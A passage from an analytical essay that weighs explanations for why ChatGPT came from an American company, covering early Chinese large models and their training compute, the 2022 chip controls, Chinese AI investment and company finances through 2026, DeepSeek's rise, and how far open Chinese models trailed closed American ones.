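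In 2024, Liu Dongmei, Party secretary of a state institute for science and technology strategy, told China Daily that Chinese companies were slightly behind because they lacked computing power, top talent and investment. Liu also wanted a better commercial ecosystem, in which companies would earn money from applications and reinvest it in research. Liu did not mention censorship or the crackdown, but a Party secretary speaking to a state newspaper was unlikely to blame either, so the omission is little evidence against those explanations. Liu did agree with Yuan, Bao and the engineer that long-term research in China had too little money.

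### How far behind the laboratories were

For a time, developers used a model's parameter count as a rough measure of its ability. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Eleven months later, Huawei and its partners released PanGu-α, which had 207 billion. The server maker Inspur followed with Yuan 1.0, which had 245 billion. Ding and Xiao write that both Chinese models appeared within a year of GPT-3, but their table dates Yuan 1.0 to October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3.

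Size alone didn't show how good a model was, because a huge model can be badly undertrained. Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens, or word fragments. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat Gopher, with 280 billion, after training on about 20 tokens per parameter. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, recounts this history in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). At 20 tokens per parameter, PanGu-α needed over 4 trillion tokens, a hundred times what it got. GPT-3 also fell short of that ratio, though by much less.

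The amount of computation used in training is a better measure. Researchers count it in petaFLOP/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion calculations a second for a day. GPT-3 took about 3,650 and PanGu-α only 796, but Yuan 1.0 took 4,095 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from December 2021, took about 3,634. Two Chinese companies had matched GPT-3's training computation within 17 to 19 months of its release, in the middle of the crackdown. That agrees with Ding's estimate, based on test results, that Chinese laboratories trailed GPT-3 by one and a half to two years.

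State laboratories did some of this work. Pengcheng Laboratory, which Yuan had cited for its political job requirements, helped develop PanGu-α and supplied computing power for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the largest Chinese model of its type at the time. Ding and Xiao suggest that such laboratories may suit large models better than ordinary research grants because the models cost so much. Their evidence counts against Yuan's suggestion that Party control left these institutions unproductive, though neither model became a popular product.

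Matching GPT-3 wasn't enough to produce ChatGPT. Ding told Asterisk that ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 less in scale than in its use of InstructGPT, OpenAI's technique for tuning a model on people's ratings. He had found nothing like it among the 26 Chinese models, though he said he might have missed something. The technique needs far less computing power than pretraining, so a lack of money doesn't explain its absence well. Ding suspected that it depended on practical know-how that isn't in published papers.

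Fear of the censors should, if anything, have encouraged Chinese laboratories to develop the technique early, because it can also steer a model away from politics. But no Chinese laboratory seems to have published such work by the end of 2022, which suggests that few were close to offering a large chatbot to the public. Censorship may have deterred them, or it may not have occurred to them that people would want one. We can't tell from the published models which explanation is right.

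### The chip controls

The export controls came too late to explain why China didn't invent ChatGPT. The United States announced them on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. They covered Nvidia's most advanced chips, the A100 and H100, and limited how fast chips could pass data to one another, which matters when thousands of them train one model. Until then, Chinese laboratories had been able to buy Nvidia's chips, and only 3 of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's study were explicitly reported as trained without them.

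Even afterwards, the effect was small at first because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia quickly released versions that stayed just under the limit. Singer and Sheehan call the impact modest, although nobody could have known in late 2022 that it would be.

Huawei is a partial exception. PanGu-α was trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, and earlier American measures had stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, from making them. Those measures may have held Huawei back, but Alibaba and Tsinghua were using Nvidia chips.

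Chips have since become the kind of obstacle Yuan's sources feared. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues visited Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference and wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that Chinese practitioners put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leaders. Chinese laboratories still train their best models largely on Nvidia-class hardware they access through partners abroad, and spend scarce engineering time adapting models to Chinese chips.

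### Investors since 2025

In the two years after the column, investors did little to disprove Yuan's complaint about them. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost 50 per cent year on year in the first quarter of 2025, while DeepSeek was drawing the world's attention. Singer and Sheehan attribute the fall to slow growth, regulatory scrutiny and geopolitical uncertainty.

Market conditions then changed, and Zhipu and another model developer, MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026. Zhipu raised HK$4.17 billion (about $535 million) and MiniMax raised HK$4.60 billion, according to *StepFun Raises $717 Million, Outpacing Newly Listed AI Rivals* (Liu, 2026). Both companies were spending several times their revenue on research. The figures below come from the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* of Knowledge Atlas Technology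 (Zhipu's registered name at the time), MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and both companies' interim results for 2026.

| Company and period | Revenue | Research and development | Adjusted net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2025 | 724 million yuan | 3.18 billion yuan | 3.18 billion yuan |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 954 million yuan | 2.13 billion yuan | 1.96 billion yuan |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $79.0 million | $252.8 million | $250.9 million |
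| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $116.6 million | $296.9 million | $293.0 million |

The adjusted losses leave out share-based pay and some one-off or paper costs. MiniMax's full loss for 2025 was $1.87 billion, but $1.59 billion of that was a paper loss, recorded because the company's rising value increased the value of its preferred shares, which it counted as debt. Zhipu's full loss was 4.72 billion yuan. On the adjusted figures, Zhipu lost about 4.4 yuan for every yuan of revenue in 2025, and MiniMax about $3.2 for every dollar. Both ratios are lower than the one in the title of China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026), which appeared before the annual accounts.

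Shareholders didn't seem to mind. Gordon (2026) reported in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* that by April 2026 Zhipu's shares had risen by more than 570 per cent from their listing price and MiniMax's by more than 470 per cent. Gordon (2026) also reported, in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, that the unlisted start-up Moonshot was valued at $10 billion in January and at just over $30 billion in a round it was close to completing in July. The Next Web's *DeepSeek's $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China's AI cash surge* (2026) reported that DeepSeek closed a $7.4 billion round in June.

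Chinese investors are now clearly willing to fund years of losses, but ChatGPT has already proved the kind of product they are funding. Their patience in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of whether they would have backed an unproven idea in 2020. MiniMax's accounts are better evidence. At the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, the company had no revenue and $74 million in assets. It probably raised much of that money before ChatGPT appeared, which would mean that some investors backed a Chinese AI laboratory during the crackdown, though on a small scale.

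Earning money at home remains difficult. Graylin and colleagues found that text models bring in little revenue within China, that video generation is the exception, and that growth comes from abroad. MiniMax earned 73 per cent of its 2025 revenue outside the mainland. Its mainland revenue is growing fast, from $8.6 million in the first half of 2025 to $45.7 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Even so, The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* describes the revenues of Zhipu and MiniMax as a fraction of what American laboratories report. This supports the engineer's December 2022 argument that Chinese companies have less income to pay for long-term research, a problem that would remain under a much more relaxed government.

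Politics still affects where the money comes from. State-backed funds anchor some of the largest funding rounds, Fortune (2026) reported. Graylin and colleagues found that central and local governments seek shares in start-ups, some of which resist because state ownership could hurt them abroad. Many foreign investors stay away, partly because of American pressure and partly because they distrust Beijing's regulation of technology. They have recent grounds for distrust. The start-up Manus moved its legal home to Singapore and agreed in late 2025 to be sold to Meta for about $2 billion. By April 2026, two of its founders were reportedly barred from leaving China.

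## What DeepSeek's success says about the argument

Almost two years after the column, DeepSeek, a company little known outside China, released a model comparable to the best American ones. Commentators have since cited DeepSeek as evidence both against and for Yuan's argument.

### What DeepSeek did

Liang Wenfeng, the son of two primary-school teachers, was born in a village in Guangdong and earned a master's degree in engineering at Zhejiang University. He co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses algorithms and AI to choose its investments and manages about $8 billion. In the summer of 2023 he started DeepSeek with the fund's backing, and it released its first model that November, according to ChinaFile. V3, released at Christmas 2024, nearly matched the leading American models. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost hundreds of billions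 of dollars in market value, the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Microsoft, Google and Amazon soon offered R1 to their cloud customers.

Much of the shock was about the price, since DeepSeek had reportedly trained its model for only $6 million (Fortune, June 2026). The figure is genuine, but it covers only the final training run of V3, not the earlier experiments or the further training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 counts 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia's H800 chips and assumes a rent of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.576 million. Zegart and Johnston write in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that experts put the true computing cost closer to half a billion dollars, more than 80 times as much. DeepSeek was efficient but not poor, so its success doesn't show that Chinese researchers can do without patient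 money, which Yuan thought they lacked.

### Being first and catching up

A common saying in the technology industry is that the United States goes from zero to one and China goes from one to 100. According to The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* (2025), AI seemed to fit this pattern for a while because people thought American start-ups were two to three years ahead.

Yuan's title asks why ChatGPT came from an American company. She left the separate question of whether a Chinese company could later build something as good mostly to the people she interviewed. Experts and investors forecast a widening gap, and Yuan quoted Xu Chenggang's warning that products like Douyin would be hard to create "once the open environment is gone".

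DeepSeek's success is mainly evidence about China's ability to catch up. V3 appeared two years after ChatGPT, and R1 appeared four months after OpenAI previewed its reasoning model, o1. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese start-up 01.AI, told the interviewer EO in 2026 that most breakthroughs in AI research still came from the United States. He said Chinese teams excel at engineering, master each breakthrough quickly and often run it more efficiently. *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* (Huang, 2025) sums up the country's path as going from 1 to 10.

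But the line between inventing and improving is blurred. World Economic Forum (2025) attributes V3's performance to two design features. Mixture-of-experts, which Google researchers had applied to language models in 2017, saves computation by dividing a model into many parts and using only a few of them for each word fragment. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek developed, saves memory by compressing the model's running record of the text so far. OpenAI also built on other people's work, since ChatGPT uses the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. DeepSeek made an original contribution, but to an existing kind of product rather than a new one.

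DeepSeek's success is still evidence about why China wasn't first, because only some of the causes Yuan gives would also hold back followers. A shortage of good training text should hold back the tenth company to build a chatbot about as much as the first, but impatience, on Jeffrey Ding's account, holds back only pioneers. Chinese companies caught up while censorship continued, which is evidence against the shortage of text as a major cause but hardly any against impatience.

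One complication is that a follower can train on answers from the leader's model. A committee of the US House of Representatives accused DeepSeek of stealing from American models. If DeepSeek did train on their answers, it had a source of good text that no Chinese company had in 2021.

### The case that DeepSeek refutes her

ChinaFile writes that R1 overturned preconceptions about Chinese AI, including the belief that censorship would keep it uncompetitive. State media went further. In *DeepSeek a wake-up call for global AI industry*, Simon (2025) argues in China Daily that anyone who thought China was merely catching up needed to wake up. Global Times' *DeepSeek demonstrates strengthen of China's homegrown innovation* attributes the company's success to two decades of spending on universities and research, and to a shift in schools from rote learning to critical thinking. The World Economic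 Forum article also credits the state, citing its 2017 AI plan, its venture funds and the room that regulators gave start-ups. If these accounts are right, the state involvement that Yuan saw as the industry's main handicap was one of its advantages.

Good evidence supports the claim about education. Zegart and Johnston studied the 223 researchers behind DeepSeek's first five papers. A 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers 356 authors across seven papers and finds that over half have never held an affiliation outside China. Sun and Zhang (2025) went too far in *DeepSeek's success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies* when they wrote that none of Liang's recruits studied overseas. Some had trained in the United States, and most of those returned home.

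But Yuan listed skilled scientists among the advantages China had a few years earlier. Her complaint was about what the system let them do. The claim about state funds doesn't fit DeepSeek well, because the hedge fund paid for the company's research.

DeepSeek's success casts more doubt on Yuan's use of investment figures. As evidence of the industry's caution, she cited 2021 data showing that American AI companies received about three times as much private investment as Chinese ones. By the time DeepSeek became famous, the ratio was twelve to one, according to Fortune. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but the funding gap had widened greatly while the gap between the best models had narrowed. Investment totals probably leave out much of what matters, including research that a hedge fund pays for itself.

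Other writers drew a wider lesson. In an April 2025 talk, Kaiser Kuo asked how many times Chinese technology had to shock Americans before they stopped being shocked (Sinica Podcast, 2025). In *The AI industrial revolution*, Chow (2026) grouped AI with electric vehicles and robots as fields in which China had shaken the West's belief in American exceptionalism. Success in manufacturing is a reason to doubt sweeping claims about Chinese innovation. It is less relevant to Yuan's argument, which concerned internet companies and AI laboratories, where control of speech matters far more than in a car factory.

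Not everyone in China treated DeepSeek as a vindication of the system. Chen (2025), in *What Insights Does DeepSeek Offer for China’s Economy?*, hoped that its breakthrough would encourage more companies to do basic research instead of remaining followers forever. This implies that Yuan had described most of the industry correctly.

### The case that DeepSeek supports her

*DeepSeek's Secret to Success*, by JS Tan, a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the company succeeded because it was so unlike the rest of Chinese technology. Tan describes an industry where employees work twelve hours a day, six days a week, report frequently to managers and are ranked against one another. DeepSeek had about 150 employees and no weekly reports, performance targets or internal contests. It hired people straight from top universities and gave computing power to the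 best ideas, regardless of seniority. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that money had never been the problem.

A transcript of a four-hour investor meeting, which neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed, gives a similar picture. In it, Liang says the first few dozen employees never thought about making a fortune or listing the company, and wouldn't have joined if they had.

Tan concludes that DeepSeek is an outlier whose success doesn't validate China's innovation system. Magnus (2025), in *China's innovation paradox*, calls DeepSeek an island of excellence and thinks limited political freedom restricts what China's AI companies can achieve. Sun and Zhang conclude from DeepSeek's success that "excessive control kills innovation".

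DeepSeek's history supports Yuan's criticism of executives for avoiding research with no revenue in sight, since the Chinese company that made the biggest impression abroad had an owner who didn't ask for revenue. It doesn't support her argument about censorship, because DeepSeek worked under the same content rules as everyone else. Her argument also fits poorly with Sun and Zhang's belief that Western observers overlooked a new generation of Chinese entrepreneurs who put basic research ahead of quick profits.

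Government pressure may have helped to create DeepSeek, the company that Tan presents as having escaped it. Tan himself writes that High-Flyer turned towards AI after regulators cracked down on speculative trading in 2021. The fund already used AI in its trading, so the crackdown can't have been the only reason, but it may have pushed Liang from finance into research. Yuan's argument covers only pressure that makes people more cautious.

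Events since then have weakened the idea that only an outsider could succeed. Tan's example of a conventional company was Zhipu, which had money from Tencent, Alibaba and a state investment vehicle, and recruited senior people from established firms. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model in the world in mid-2026. Alibaba, the best-known target of the tech crackdown, also makes some of the most widely used open models. Tan had written that the real test was whether the state-supported mainstream could produce more companies like DeepSeek. The mainstream has produced models as good as DeepSeek's, though it hasn't obviously copied DeepSeek's way of working.

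DeepSeek has also moved closer to that mainstream. Its $7.4 billion round in 2026 (more than 50 billion yuan) was its first outside funding. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and a national AI investment fund also took part, according to Guiji Guancha Pro (2026). None of this money paid for V3 or R1, so it doesn't change the explanation of their success, but it will make DeepSeek's later models poor evidence of what a company can do outside the system.

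### A looser policy after 2022

Yuan could have been right about China in 2022 even if later changes made the argument out of date. *Uncomfortably close*, an account of how Chinese AI caught up, describes how Baidu had experimented with language models for years but hesitated to release one to the public, and how Alibaba was among the first companies to adapt to the "new permissive environment" that followed the government's 2023 rules. Sun and Zhang likewise write that increasingly restrictive regulation had stifled enthusiasm for innovation until mid-2023, when the government began to loosen it.

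Liang started DeepSeek in the same summer that officials released the softened AI rules. That timing fits well with the view that DeepSeek's success is what we would expect from Yuan's argument once officials had removed some of the obstacles.

Yet policy began to loosen in late 2022, just as ChatGPT's release made it clear that people wanted a chatbot. Investors and executives would have become bolder after that even if policy had stayed the same. The two changes came so close together that we can't tell from DeepSeek's history how much each contributed.

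The loosening was also limited, since censorship and the Party's influence over private business remained. So this explanation helps defend the claim that the crackdown made companies timid for a few years. It does little to defend Xu's broader theory that the political system itself prevents this kind of innovation, because that system was still in place when R1 appeared.

### What Yuan and Xu have said since

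Yuan does not appear to have published a reassessment of the column since DeepSeek's release. AI came up only in passing in her New Year broadcast on the podcast Bumingbai (不明白播客), *新年直播丨2026年,如何当好中国人?* (2026) ("How to be a good Chinese in 2026?"). She read out a letter from a listener who named AI, clean energy and the trade surplus as Chinese strengths despite the weak economy, and asked whether the Chinese model might defeat democracy. Yuan thought the question came from fear, and said she had recently been wondering herself whether we might all end up living in Xi Jinping's world. This suggests that she takes China's power seriously, but she didn't say how that fits with her 2023 column.

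In January 2026 Xu told the journal 中国民主季刊 ("China Democracy Quarterly") that the gap between Chinese models and the best closed American ones was widening. His main evidence was economic. He said the United States and its allies had more than ten times China's computing power for AI, and that the difference in investment was just as large. He also said OpenAI had about a billion users and revenue that was tripling each year, while Chinese companies gave their models away or sold them very cheaply, and so lost both income and useful feedback from customers.

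Xu conceded that test scores didn't clearly show a widening gap, but he regards income as the better measure. In his view, an industrial revolution happens when new technology earns so much that investors keep funding it and society can afford to compensate the people it displaces. A state that develops AI for strategic reasons can keep up for a while at a loss, as the Soviet Union did in electronics, until the losses become too great.

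This test differs from the one implied by Xu's 2023 prediction, which was about how good Chinese models would be. The change fits his theory, and others who follow the field also stress money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term prospects of open models as a question of economics more than ability. But the change also means that no Chinese model, however good, could prove Xu wrong.

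Some of his supporting claims were too strong. He said that most Chinese investment in AI came from the government because companies saw no way to profit, but Liang and Tencent supplied about 30 billion of the 50 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised later that year. He also said that Chinese AI services had completely failed to break into foreign markets, but MiniMax earned most of its 2025 revenue outside the mainland.

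Xu's account of how China caught up is more persuasive. He credits decades of openness, during which Chinese students trained abroad and foreign companies set up laboratories in China. He said senior Chinese researchers call Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing the Whampoa of Chinese AI, after the academy that trained many of the country's generals in the 1920s. A scientist could train at the laboratory without leaving China, so DeepSeek's largely home-grown team doesn't contradict him. He expects the gap to reopen as these contacts shrink, and the speed to depend on how fast China closes itself off.

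### Renewed control

DeepSeek's fame brought it closer attention from the state. In March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that officials were screening potential investors. Two founders of Manus later faced travel bans too. With such limits the state treats researchers as a national asset, but it also cuts the contacts abroad that Xu considers so important, and it may discourage talented people from joining successful companies.

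In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed curbs on AI exports. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a research institute in Washington, says the proposal covers the country's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones. He advises the United States to respond by publishing more open-weight models rather than imposing its own ban. Chinese laboratories have won most of their users abroad with open-weight models. If the curbs covered these models, they would hurt the laboratories' reach sooner than their research.

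If looser policy helped Chinese companies catch up, tighter policy should eventually slow them down. The 2026 model rankings show no sign of a slowdown yet, but the new measures are recent and much milder than those of 2020 to 2022.

### Where Chinese models stood in 2026

Chinese companies dominate open-weight AI. They had made 17 of the 20 best open-weight models in a ranking that ChinaFile cited after the second half of 2025. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index, which is run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag between the two models at 3.4 months.

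The strongest models overall are American and closed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On its index, that gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Researchers disagree about whether open models are catching up with closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures how much earlier a closed model reached the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. On that basis, V3 was almost ten months behind in December 2024, but the lag in mid-2026 was only two to three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 separate tests, finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. The findings conflict partly because of their starting points, since R1 came out only a month after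 V3 but was much better at reasoning.

The estimated gap also depends on which tests are used. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or its questions can end up in the training data, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap. All these figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, so they overstate how far behind China is if a Chinese company keeps its strongest model closed.
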